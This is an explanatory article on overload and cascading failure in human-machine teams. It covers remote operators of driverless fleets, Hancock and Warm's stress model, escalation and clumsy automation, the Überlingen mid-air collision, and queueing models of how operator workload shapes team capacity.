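# Dynamic instability in overloaded human-machine teams

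## What dynamic instability means

Dynamic instability is the range of demand in which a person, or a team of people and machines, no longer adapts reliably to the work, and failure becomes more likely but is not yet complete. The idea comes from research on human stress. In *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention*, Hancock and Warm (1989) argued that a task demanding sustained attention is itself a primary source of stress, and they modelled how people adapt to that stress and where adaptation fails. Their term never became standard in research on people and machines. Writers on control rooms or remote driving are more likely to say overload, strain or high workload, and an engineer may take "instability" in the stricter sense of a system that fails to return to its resting state after a disturbance. That sense becomes useful once unfinished work starts to accumulate, although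 Hancock and Warm were writing about a person under stress.

### One operator and a fleet

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors automated systems and steps in when needed. A remote operator who helps self-driving vehicles is about the simplest example. When a vehicle comes to road works that its software cannot handle, or has no legal permission to handle, it sends a request to a control centre. The operator looks at the camera pictures, proposes a way through and turns to the next request. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) classes this job as remote assistance, in which the operator gives guidance and the vehicle does the driving. In remote control, the operator must instead supervise the vehicle continuously and can intervene in its functions.

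Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a large assistance service for driverless taxis. In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time. The agents answer specific requests, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. Because they do not watch the vehicles continuously, they presumably come to each request without having followed the events that led to it.

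Those figures work out at about 43 vehicles per agent. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade-press item that relays an industry newsletter, gives 40 for the Chinese company WeRide and 20 for its competitor Pony AI, and adds that WeRide has one operator for every three cars in Saudi Arabia. Such ratios do not measure load, because load also depends on how often each vehicle sends a request. An operator with 40 vehicles that each send one request a day gets fewer than two requests an hour, while an operator with three vehicles that each send one every ten minutes gets eighteen. None of the seven companies that answered the inquiry behind the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* would disclose how often their vehicles send requests.

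Demand is the work the situation requires, regardless of who does it, such as eighteen requests an hour, each from a vehicle that needs a route. Workload is the effort and attention a person needs to meet that demand. Hancock and Chignell (1988), in *Mental workload dynamics in adaptive interface design*, plotted workload on three axes: the effective time for action, the perceived distance from the goal, and the effort needed to reach the goal in that time. In their scheme, a stopped vehicle with traffic building up behind it can create more workload for the operator than the same vehicle on an empty road, though each counts as one request.

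Capacity is the rate at which the team can complete work correctly in its present state. This rate can change. Bainbridge (2021), in *Processes underlying human performance*, lists external and internal stressors and differences between individuals among the influences on how much a person can process. Suppose each request from a vehicle takes two minutes. An operator who never pauses completes 30 an hour, so if 36 arrive, six are still waiting when the hour ends. Those six are the backlog, the tasks that need attention and have not yet received it.

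An experiment in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) shows why demand and workload need separate names. In a simulator, 23 people with no experience of remote operation had 120 seconds to guide one, two, three or four vehicles at once through road works. They drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or chose among paths that the software proposed. Average workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here out of 20, rose from 5.50 with one vehicle to 9.54 with four. It also rose from 6.06 when people chose a ready-made path to 9.74 when they drew their own, averaged over the same numbers of vehicles. Changing the interface alone therefore affected workload nearly as much as a fourfold rise in demand. The participants were young (24 on average) and new to the job, so the numbers themselves should not be used to plan staffing.

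### Hancock and Warm's model

*Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress* (Szalma and Teo, 2012) describes the model's three elements in detail. The input is everything the task and its surroundings demand, and an analyst can specify it without reference to how any individual responds. Adaptation is the general human response to that input: arousal, stress hormone release, appraisal of the situation and attempts to cope with it. The output is what a particular person does, which depends on that person's skill, habits and chosen way of coping. Two operators at identical desks therefore share an input and much of their adaptation but may produce quite different outputs.

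Hancock and Warm treat the task as the dominant part of the input, ahead of noise or heat, and describe it along two dimensions. Information rate covers the timing of the task, which for the fleet operator includes how fast requests arrive and how long the operator has to answer each one. Information structure covers the task's spatial organisation and its meaning to the person, such as the number of camera views and how easily the operator can tell which vehicle is in trouble. Either dimension can push a person out of stable adaptation, and the two interact. No one has a formula for their combined effect, and Szalma and Teo consider it premature to write one.

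People adapt successfully across a wide middle range of demand. Hancock and Warm call this dynamic stability and draw it as a plateau. They place nested zones, each with its own threshold, around the centre of the plateau, so a person who has left an inner zone may still be well inside an outer one.

| Level of demand | What happens to the person | What it might look like at the fleet desk |
|---|---|---|
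| Inside the normative threshold | Ordinary fluctuations call for no adjustment | Requests come singly and the operator handles them by routine |
| Between the normative and comfort thresholds | Effort rises without distress, and performance holds or improves | Requests overlap now and then, and the operator concentrates harder |
| Between the comfort and psychological thresholds | Felt workload and stress rise while performance holds | Every vehicle still gets a correct answer in time, at growing strain |
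| Between the psychological and physiological thresholds | Performance falls despite extra effort, or the person disengages | Vehicles wait too long or get wrong answers |
| Beyond the physiological threshold | The body's own regulation fails | The operator collapses |

Dynamic instability begins at the comfort threshold and ends where adaptation has failed at every level. The main prediction is that a person loses comfort first, then task performance, then physiological function. Hancock and Warm define psychological adaptation by the attention a person has available, and physiological adaptation by the body's ability to keep its internal state steady.

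The last stage is easiest to picture in heat. *Sustained Attention Under Thermal Stress* (Hancock, 1986) reviews studies of people who kept watch in hot surroundings. Hancock concluded that their performance degrades as the body's heat balance is disturbed, and breaks down markedly once deep body temperature measurably shifts. Attention therefore suffers while the person is still conscious and working, which fits the predicted order but also suggests that the outer two thresholds are not independent. A queue of requests in an air-conditioned room is unlikely to push anyone to the physiological threshold, so the comfort and psychological thresholds matter more in designing most supervisory work.

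In this model, too little demand destabilises people much as too much does, and comfort, performance and bodily function fail in the same order. Temperature is again the clearest example, since extreme cold and extreme heat both impair performance, whereas Hancock and Warm thought noise was harmful only in excess. At the fleet desk, the concern would be a long quiet shift. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, reports that the assistance staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, work twelve-hour day or night shifts with breaks, and some of those hours may bring few requests. However, there is little evidence for the underload half of the model. Szalma and Teo noted that direct evidence was lacking for complex mental tasks, and *The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* found overload at high event rates but no underload at low ones.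 It would be rash to add requests to an operator's shift based on this half of the model alone.

### Why rising effort counts as instability

The model calls the stretch between the comfort and psychological thresholds unstable, which is odd because the operator is still answering every request correctly. Szalma and Teo concede that it would not be unstable if results were the only criterion of successful adaptation. The effort that keeps performance steady as demand rises is called compensatory effort, and here it is working as it should.

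They answer that adapting takes effort, and that an assessment should include that effort. They assume that biological systems tend towards the state that uses the least energy. A person who has to work harder to produce the same result has moved away from that state, and the extra effort draws down resources they would need if demand rose again. This makes the person more vulnerable to failure, even though their results haven't changed. The psychologist Robert Hockey called this a latent performance decrement, meaning a loss that has already occurred but doesn't show yet.

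The practical conclusion holds even if a sceptic rejects the broad premise about least energy, because it requires only that a person cannot raise effort without limit. Suppose two operators each clear twenty requests an hour without error, one with ease and the other at full effort. If both receive five more requests, only the first can work harder to handle them. A manager who judges the two by output will have no reason to treat them differently until the second starts to miss vehicles.

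The rule has two qualifications. First, more effort is not always a sign of danger. Below the comfort threshold, people also work harder as demand rises, and they may perform better as a result. Hockey described this healthy state as effort without distress. Second, effort can drop past the psychological threshold. Some people keep straining while their results fall, but others give up, and their workload and performance then decline together. A low workload rating from an operator who is missing requests may therefore be the worst reading.

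### From one person to a team

Hancock and Warm's model describes one person. Their abstract speaks of "the failure of an operator", and every zone in the model is a zone of human adaptation. Applying the model to a team that includes machines is an inference, and the 1989 paper is not evidence for the result. In *Knowledge-Based Load Leveling and Task Allocation in Human-Machine Systems*, Chignell and Hancock observed that conventional systems allocate tasks on the premise of a flexible human operator, who most often has to compensate for the machine. In the fleet, the operator's share of the work may therefore jump while total demand on the team stays constant, because a change in the weather or a new construction site has taken some streets out of the software's range.

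Sharing also lets errors pass from one partner to the other. The companies in the Senate inquiry all claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Yet the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The case shows that a check by the machine may fail to catch a human mistake, and the model gives reason to expect mistakes past the psychological threshold. Nothing in the account suggests that this operator had too much to do.

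A queue changes the model more deeply. In the 1989 scheme, the input can be specified independently of the person's response, and the person's condition depends only on current demand. Neither holds for a team with a backlog. An operator who receives twenty requests an hour with nothing waiting is in a different position from one who receives twenty with fifteen vehicles already stopped, because of what happened earlier. What the operator fails to do also affects later demand. In the simulation that Colley and colleagues built, a vehicle left too long without instructions causes a traffic jam in its lane.

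Handovers themselves add work. Each time a task passes from the machine to the person, the operator must first work out where the vehicle is, why it stopped and what is near it. Colley and colleagues cite a judgement by Cummings and co-workers that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a vehicle at high speed within seconds. They also relay a question from Hashimoto and co-workers that anyone planning staffing has to answer: how many additional operators does a team need when one vehicle occupies the person who was looking after several? Tasks also have to go back to the machine. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks, and the feedback included uncertainty about when a vehicle could drive itself again.

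With these additions, the predicted order of failure (comfort, then performance, then physiology) no longer holds for the team as a whole. An operator who takes requests one at a time, at a steady pace, may stay comfortable while the queue of stopped vehicles grows. Software near its limits shows nothing like the strain that comes before a person's errors, unless its designers build in a signal. The order remains a prediction about the human member of the team, and a designer needs separate measures for the queue and the machine.

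### Three ways to fail

A team can fail suddenly. If the control centre loses its network connection, for example, no waiting vehicle gets an answer, whether or not the operator was busy. Overload may also make a person's performance drop abruptly. Hancock and Warm argued that the thresholds between zones may be sudden breaks, whereas Hockey expected a gradual decline.

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance, roughly in step with rising demand. Some results of the road-works experiment fit this pattern. One summed measure of how far the vehicles strayed from the middle of the lane averaged 100 with one vehicle, 117 with two, 134 with three and 125 with four, so performance worsened but did not collapse. Missed requests also increased with the number of vehicles under every interface, but when four vehicles needed help at once, the gap widened drastically for participants who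 had to draw each path by hand. Whether a decline is graceful therefore depends on the interface and the measure, as well as on the person.

A cascade is a series of failures in which each raises demand or lowers capacity and so helps cause the next. The experiment could not have produced a full cascade, because all the requests in a trial arrived together and no new ones followed. On a street, new requests keep arriving. A vehicle that has waited too long blocks its lane, and other vehicles in the fleet get stuck in the jam and send their own requests. The hurried operator then gives one of them a poor route, and it stops again further on. Safety researchers study such sequences under the names escalation and decompensation.

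What happens when demand returns to normal distinguishes a cascade from the other two better than speed does, since a cascade may take hours to build and a sudden failure may stay confined to one vehicle. Performance that has merely degraded in step with demand should recover in step too. In a cascade, the team may keep getting worse because it still has the backlog and may have lost some of the capacity it needs to clear it.

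A fallback can protect each vehicle without clearing the fleet's backlog of requests. Interiano explains that Aurora requires a truck whose request goes unanswered to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This may well prevent a crash. But if the operator failed to respond because too many requests came in, each truck that pulls over stays in the backlog, and some will need more help to get moving again than they needed originally.

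## Tracing how one failure causes the next

Before a system goes into service, a designer can look for knock-on effects by mapping how each task affects later ones. One such effect is the extra help a truck needs after it pulls over.

1. List the tasks that the team carries out in a busy hour. Include the machines' tasks, and the ones that rarely appear in a job description, such as checking that an earlier answer worked or asking for help.
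2. For each task, ask what a delay or an omission would add to later demand, and what it would take from later capacity. Note roughly how long the task can wait before either effect begins.
3. Draw an arrow from the task to every other task that becomes larger, harder or slower as a result.
4. Follow the arrows. A path that leads back to where it started is a possible cascade. If many paths pass through one person, screen or telephone line, losing it could start several kinds of trouble at once.

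For the fleet operator, the answers might look like this:

| Task | What a delay or omission adds to later demand | What it takes from later capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a stopped vehicle | Vehicles stuck behind it send requests of their own | The operator must take in a scene that has changed since the request arrived |
| Check that the vehicle got through | The same vehicle may stop again further on | Little |
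| Mark a closed street so that other vehicles avoid it | Every vehicle that drives into the street sends a request | Little |
| Call in a second operator | Nothing directly | Help comes later, and a busier operator has to brief the newcomer |
| Take a break | Nothing | Work becomes slower and less accurate for the rest of the shift |

These entries are guesses until someone compares them with the control centre's records. Even the traffic jam in the top row comes from Colley and colleagues' simulation, and real streets may behave differently.

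Marking closed streets deserves the most attention here, because it prevents requests for help but is the easiest job to put off. Suppose it takes one minute to mark a street and two minutes to help a vehicle that has driven into it. A hurried operator will be tempted to skip the marking, because no vehicle is waiting for it. Each vehicle that then enters the street takes up two minutes of the operator's time, which leaves even less for marking.

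Some loops die out on their own. If ten late answers lead to three extra requests, the problem fades after a few rounds, but if they lead to twelve, it keeps growing until something else stops it. The outcome depends partly on the team's spare capacity, which a designer can estimate.

### The escalation principle

In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, Woods and Patterson (2000) drew on observations of how people in supervisory control respond to real and simulated incidents. These observations repeatedly showed that as a problem spread, the people dealing with it had to think and coordinate more, and weaknesses in their tools began to cause them trouble. Woods and Patterson call this the escalation principle.

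A chain of failures starts with a single event in the system the operators are monitoring. The effects spread through the physical and functional connections between parts, so one fault produces a series of disturbances over time. In a process plant, one fault may set off a large number of alarms. At the fleet desk, a burst water main might close a junction, stopping the nearest vehicles and then the ones behind them.

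The disturbances give people more to think about, starting with more readings to watch, which keep changing. People also have to form explanations and drop those that new data contradict, protect whatever still works, check whether their actions had any effect, and rewrite plans that no longer fit. Unlike six unrelated requests on an ordinary day, six stopped vehicles require an operator to work out whether they have one cause or several, and whether the advice given to the first still holds for the sixth.

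The need for coordination grows at the same time. If someone else has the necessary knowledge, the operator has to find that person and explain the situation. The operator also has to tell people whose own work is at risk. In the case of the burst main, these could include the police, the dispatch office and any colleague whose vehicles are heading for the same junction. All of these conversations take time that the operator could otherwise spend moving vehicles.

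The tempo rises once people have recognised the event, and some decisions cannot be reversed after a certain deadline. Woods and Patterson note that an action that is late, unsuitable or taken too quickly can make the next stage of the incident harder. When that happens, the escalation has become a cascade, because failing to handle one disturbance helps to cause another.

Woods and Patterson generalised the principle from cases. They did not measure how steeply the work rises, and they expected the slope to differ between fields. Part of the principle has experimental support. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Clewley and Nixon (2021) tested 65 airline pilots on safety events that ranged from typical to unusual. They concluded that how typical an event is matters more when the signs of trouble come and go than when they settle into a stable picture. That fits the claim that situations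 outside the textbook demand more thought, but it does not show how much coordination they demand.

### The shuttle leak

In Woods and Patterson's main example, which ended well, a ground controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit several minutes into a space shuttle's ascent. The team immediately recognised a leak and had to decide whether to abort the ascent. A quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the abort limit planners had set beforehand, so the shuttle continued into orbit.

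The work then multiplied. The controllers told the flight director and the rest of the team about the leak. They wanted to learn more about it before the ascent ended, but this conflicted with their aim of protecting the power units. To get more diagnostic information, they decided to change the order in which the units would shut down, and the team passed the new plan to the astronauts. Controllers of other systems and the engineers who had designed the units then wanted to know how the leak affected them. People held a series of meetings about what might happen later in the flight, including during a planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. Some questions that people thought were settled came up again.

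Demand rose a great deal, but capacity rose with it. Because the limit had been fixed in advance, the most urgent decision took only a short calculation. The controllers also worked on voice loops, which are shared audio channels. Others could overhear the updates to the flight director and the astronauts, so the mechanical controllers did not have to brief everyone separately. Extra specialists joined, and the meetings gave them a chance to catch mistakes in the first assessment.

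Adding people usually takes time, because somebody has to explain the situation to them. Mission control shortens the explanation by having its on-call staff study the mission before anything goes wrong. A remote operator who calls over a colleague from another city's fleet can't rely on such preparation, and may spend several minutes explaining.

We can't conclude that these arrangements alone contained the problem. The symptom was clear, the leak was slow enough for the ascent to continue, and there is no comparison case without the voice loops. Still, each arrangement corresponds to an arrow on the map that a designer could try to weaken: the thinking an anomaly requires, the briefing it requires, or the delay before help becomes useful.

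### Clumsy automation

Machines can make the escalation worse. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. Woods and Patterson took up the idea and argued that automation should be judged by how its extra tasks are spread across quiet and busy periods, and by whether people can still manage their workload as a situation gets worse, rather than by average workload.

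A tool can reduce an operator's average workload and still overload them in busy hours. Suppose a fleet operator works a twelve-hour shift, with six requests an hour for ten quiet hours and 28 an hour for two busy ones. Each request takes two minutes. The company introduces a tool that proposes routes. In quiet hours, it saves 30 seconds per request. In busy hours, when several vehicles need the same gap in traffic, its proposals conflict, and resolving them takes the operator an extra 20 seconds per request. Over the shift, the tool saves 30 minutes and adds about 19, so average workload falls. But the work in each busy hour rises from 56 minutes to about 65, so an operator who could previously keep up now falls behind.

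The evidence from cockpits is mostly pilots' opinions of their aircraft. Wiener studied Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years for *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989). The pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying an advanced aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload and errors. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* describes cockpits that demand less visible physical work but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

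Woods, Dekker and colleagues give the flight management computer, which pilots program with the route, as an example of clumsy automation. If air traffic control changes the route shortly before landing, the crew may have to reprogram the computer when they are already busy. Hutchins (1999) found that pilots were even more positive about automation overall than those Wiener had studied ten years earlier, but agreed more strongly that programming the computer distracted them from flying. He suggested that the two airlines may have had different policies, or that denser air traffic may have required more reprogramming in flight. If traffic was the reason, the automation had become clumsier without any change in its design.

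None of this measures how much work the computer added in the busiest minutes. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* presents added work at peak times only as a possible effect of automation. It also raises the possibility that automation changes the strategies people use to cope with a heavy workload. For example, an operator who used to sort requests by urgency might start taking them in the order the software lists them.

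Early diagnostic AI had a similar problem. Woods and Patterson describe expert systems, which used stored expert knowledge to work out a diagnosis and then explained it. This seemed satisfactory when the problem wasn't changing. But when a fault was still developing, the explanation appeared while the person was already testing hypotheses and watching the effects of earlier actions. The person then had to compare it with other displays, which took attention away from the process. Many practitioners ignored the programs. The nuclear industry had already had much the same experience in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate fault diagnosis by other means and gave up.

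Developers can miss this for years because escalating situations are relatively rare. Skilled users also hide it by skipping steps, avoiding certain modes or switching a system off when things get busy, so the work still gets done. A designer drawing the map should therefore list the tasks that the automation creates, such as confirming, re-entering and acknowledging, and ask how long each takes when ten vehicles are waiting.

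### Decompensation

Users who work around a poor tool are compensating for it, and their capacity to compensate can run out. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call it decompensation when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while disturbances keep coming. At first, a person's effort, an automatic control loop or a helpful colleague may make up for the growing disturbance, so results stay normal. Once that capacity runs out, results get worse even if the disturbance is growing no faster than before.

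For example, an operator who can complete 30 vehicle requests an hour receives 15 in the first hour of a shift, and each later hour brings three more than the one before. The operator answers every request for six hours, so a manager who counts unanswered requests sees only zeros. Meanwhile, the operator's spare capacity shrinks from 15 requests an hour to none. Three vehicles are waiting at the end of the seventh hour, nine at the end of the eighth, and eighteen at the end of the ninth. The load has been rising all shift, but the manager learns of the problem only after the spare capacity that could have helped is gone.

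Hockey's latent decrement describes this hidden loss in a single person. The loss can be even harder to see in a machine, because software near its limit shows no signs of fatigue. For example, driving software might steer each vehicle in a fleet around flooded streets. As long as one detour remains open, the operator receives no requests. When that detour also floods, a large part of the fleet requests help within minutes, and the operator faces the problem at its worst without having seen it develop.

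Woods and Branlat illustrate their patterns with urban firefighting and crisis management, so the evidence for decompensation, like that for escalation, comes from cases. They also describe how people in different roles can work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally while the combined result is harmful, and how an organisation can cling to behaviour that worked in the past. Both patterns are easy to miss on a map of tasks, since either can occur without anyone delaying or omitting a task.

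### When overload becomes a cascade

A team with no slack fails immediately. A cascade can occur only if the team has enough slack to keep working for a while and its tasks are connected enough for a failure in one to affect the next. Several conditions make this combination more likely, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Field cases and the theory of stress give reasonably good support to the claim that a team hides trouble by compensating for it. This delays the call for help. By the time anyone outside the team notices, the team has used up the spare effort it needed to get through the handover to reinforcements.

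The claim that postponed work grows is supported mainly by argument, though the argument is convincing for some tasks. A vehicle blocking a lane takes more work to deal with the longer it is left, because other vehicles arrive behind it, whereas a shift report takes the same time to write tomorrow as today. Designers have to settle this for each task, and it helps to know how much extra work a delay of one, five or twenty minutes creates.

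The claim that overhead grows with the backlog also rests largely on reasoning. An operator can choose between two waiting vehicles at a glance, but with fifteen has to scan a list, remember which scenes have already been looked at, reconsider the order as new requests come in, and deal with passengers who want to know when they will move. This extra work reduces the rate at which the operator gets vehicles moving again. Woods and Patterson observed people handling more tasks at once as problems spread, which supports the direction of the effect but does not show its size.

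Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches another quickly, with little in between to absorb it. The spread of disturbances in the incidents Woods and Patterson studied is evidence that coupling matters. However, coupling can be so tight that there is no time for a cascade, as when the control centre loses its network connection. A cascade is more likely when coupling passes trouble on but leaves people some time to react badly to it.

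The best experimental evidence concerns many machines needing help at once. Missed requests rose in the road-works experiment, which shows overload but not the cascade that might follow. There is also reason to expect machines to fail together, since they run the same software and drive through the same storms. Forty vehicles that each need help once a day are easy to handle if their requests arrive independently, but a single hailstorm could make all forty need help within fifteen minutes.

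Nobody appears to have tested whether these conditions together make cascades more common than immediate failures. A designer should treat them as reasons to investigate, but cannot add them up into a score.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates aircraft accidents, reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar data, radio recordings and interviews. The report gives times in UTC.

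The Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace. Two controllers were on the night shift, but management had for years tolerated one of them going to rest when traffic thinned out. He left at about 21:15 for a lounge that was out of earshot. The remaining controller now did the planning, the radar control and some of the supervisor's duties. The one assistant still in the room was not qualified to control traffic.

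The same night, technicians were changing how the centre divided its airspace. By 21:18 the controller's workstation was in a fallback mode that no longer matched radar targets with flight plans automatically or gave a visual warning of conflicts. After 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. The controller had refused the first request to switch the telephones off because he needed them, but agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again. Like most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed, he did not fully know which functions the fallback mode removed.

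No one told the neighbouring centres about the telephones. The centre's manual required this but did not say whose job it was. Two extra staff were there to support the work, one of them close to the controller's desk, but nobody had explained their role to him, so he did not know how to make full use of their help.

A delayed Airbus then approached Friedrichshafen, a small airport on the lake. Neither controller had known it was coming when one of them went to rest. The remaining controller had to guide it from a second workstation, which used a different radio frequency and radar scale, and move between the two. He also had to reach the airport by telephone. The backup line did not work, so he had the assistant look for another number, and that failed too. After discussing other options, he asked the Airbus crew to contact the airport themselves. The manual required a controller to give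 an approach unrestricted attention, and the BFU concluded that the situation needed at least two controllers.

Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing routes. A controller in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, got an automatic conflict warning at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36, staff at Karlsruhe tried eleven times to phone Zurich and heard first a busy signal and later a ringing tone. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

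The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an on-board system that detects other aircraft and announces whether to climb or descend to avoid them. Seven seconds after the controller began to speak, TCAS announced "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and misstated which side the other aircraft was on. Both crews were now descending. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before impact, but the controller did not hear them.

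A map of the failures would show one path starting with the dead telephones, which made the Airbus take longer to deal with than normal. The extra work probably kept the controller's attention away from the crossing aircraft, so he detected the conflict late. His instruction therefore came at almost the same time as the TCAS command and contradicted it. Each failure on this path helped cause the next by adding to demand or by taking away attention or time. A second path also starts with the dead telephones, which kept Karlsruhe's warning from getting through.

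The BFU identified several other factors that did not result from an earlier failure that night, including the resting colleague, the missing visual warning and the inconsistent rules on TCAS. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collision, and international documents were unclear or contradictory about the right response to TCAS. These factors belong on the map as missing barriers, with no arrow leading into them. Drawing everything as one chain would wrongly suggest that repairing the telephones would also have fixed the rules.

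### Testing the links

We can test a link by asking whether the collision would still have happened without it. The answers below are judgements, except for one that Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, checked by simulation.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Both controllers are at work | One watches the crossing aircraft while the other handles the Airbus, so the collision is very likely avoided |
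| The visual warning works | The controller probably sees the conflict in time, if he looks at a screen |
| The direct telephone lines work | Karlsruhe can warn Zurich more than a minute before the controller acted |
| The Airbus does not come | The controller has one workstation to watch and probably notices sooner |
| Someone hears the audible warning in Zurich | Little changes |
| The Tupolev's crew follows TCAS | The aircraft pass at a safe vertical distance, according to Eurocontrol's simulation |
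| The controller gives no instruction | The Tupolev's crew hears only "climb" and probably obeys |
| The Boeing stays at 32,000 feet | There is no conflict |

The two Zurich warnings show why the map should include timing. The system issued the audible warning at 21:35:00, and nobody present heard it, though technicians later found no fault in it. The controller had given his first instruction 11 seconds earlier, so the warning could not have prompted him to act sooner. The visual warning would have been due at about 21:33, nearly two minutes before he acted, because it was set to appear two minutes before aircraft came within the distance that set off the audible one. The BFU thought that he could easily have resolved the conflict alone if he had known about it earlier.

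The controller's instruction was a sensible attempt to separate the aircraft, and it could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Boeing's descent would also have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. These actions match Woods and Branlat's description of people working at cross-purposes, and neither crew could have known from its own cockpit that its manoeuvre cancelled out the other's. Eurocontrol also analysed a TCAS modification that engineers had developed before the accident. It would have reversed the system's commands during the descent, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

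The bottom row shows a weakness of the test. The Boeing was on its way to 32,000 feet when its captain asked for 36,000, and Zurich approved the climb. Refusing it would almost certainly have prevented the accident, but aircraft change level all the time and no one would propose a ban. Anything necessary for an accident passes the test, even if there was nothing wrong with it. A link is worth fixing if people could also have seen beforehand that it made accidents more likely. Working alone meets that standard. In May 2001 the same controller had been involved in a case where two aircraft came too close, and he had no second controller then either to monitor the traffic and back him up. The BFU concluded from this parallel that the system had a weakness, and saw no reason to doubt his general competence.

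Anyone who knows how the night ended will find it hard to judge the decisions fairly. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) discuss how knowing the outcome affects what people call an error. Letting a colleague rest at 21:15 was routine. When the controller gave up the telephones at 21:23, he was agreeing to scheduled maintenance on a night when he expected little traffic. The BFU considered it understandable that he saw no need to call his colleague back. A map drawn after an accident also leaves out every night when one controller worked alone and nothing happened, which makes the accident look more inevitable than it was.

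The analyst's choice of starting point also matters. *Final Report*, a later review of the BFU's investigation, looks beyond the control room that night and puts more weight on how the organisation prepared for the technical work. If the analysis starts with that preparation, the dead telephones are the result of poor planning several days earlier, and the controller's consent to them matters much less. The imagined alternatives are also less certain than they look in a table, because people act differently when circumstances change. If two controllers had been working, both might have turned to the telephone problem. A designer can limit these distortions by drawing the map before anything has gone wrong, then tracing ordinary shifts through it to see how often an event occurs without causing the next one on the map.

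## Calculating how much extra load a team can absorb

A task map shows how one failure could lead to the next, but not how big a surge would start that chain. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate. Its simplest model is too optimistic but still worth working through.

### A queue that always recovers

Suppose one remote operator can finish one request a minute on average. Requests come in at random, independently of each other, and some take longer than others. In the standard textbook version of this queue, the average number of requests in the system, including the one in hand, is

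u / (1 − u)

where u is utilization, the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the operator can finish requests. The formula rests on a balance. Over a long period, the number of requests must rise from three to four as often as it falls from four to three, and the same holds for every other step. Each additional request is therefore less likely than the one before by a factor of u, and the average follows from that.

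The formula gives 1.5 requests in the system at 0.6 arrivals a minute and 9 at 0.9. This 50% increase in demand multiplies the number of requests by six and raises the average time from request to answer from 2.5 minutes to 10. All of the waiting comes from random variation in when requests arrive and how long they take. If a request came exactly every 67 seconds and each took exactly 60, the operator would be just as busy as at 0.9 arrivals a minute, but no vehicle would ever wait for another.

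This queue has no tipping point, meaning a backlog so large that it keeps growing even when new work arrives at the normal rate. If 50 vehicles stop at once, the operator still finishes one request a minute while 0.6 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 0.4 a minute and clears in about two hours. At 0.9 arrivals a minute, the same surge still clears but takes more than eight hours, which is longer than many shifts. There is no tipping point because the operator is assumed to work as fast with 50 vehicles waiting as with one, which people who have watched a busy control room may doubt.

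### When speed depends on recent work

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, drop that assumption. They give the operator a state x between 0 and 1 that tracks how busy the operator has recently been:

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

Here b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while the operator is idle, so x rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant τ sets how long past activity continues to affect x. If τ is five minutes, a fully rested operator who works for five minutes without a break reaches a state of 0.63. The time a task takes depends on x when the operator starts it. Savla and Frazzoli have in mind a U-shaped curve, where tasks take the least time at a moderate level of activity and longer when the operator has been idle or has had no rest. They take it from the Yerkes-Dodson law, a long-standing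 claim in psychology that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines.

Savla and Frazzoli then look for the highest arrival rate at which the queue stays bounded if a controller may delay tasks but never drop them. In one cycle, the operator starts a task, finishes it, and rests until their state x returns to its starting value. The cycle's length depends on that starting value, and the shortest possible cycle sets the maximum rate. They prove that no pattern of long and short breaks can sustain a higher rate than repeating the shortest cycle. They also prove that the controller can reach this limit simply by releasing the next task only when x is at or below a fixed threshold.

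Savla and Frazzoli's follow-up, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, uses a curve from an earlier experiment in which a task takes 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds. A task takes 99 seconds for someone fully rested (x = 0), 61 seconds for someone who has been working without pause (x = 1), and 21 seconds at best, in between. An operator who takes every task immediately during a long surge ends up finishing about one a minute. With τ at five minutes, the best cycle on this curve is roughly 22 seconds of work and 11 of rest, which gives 1.8 tasks a minute, nearly double the output.

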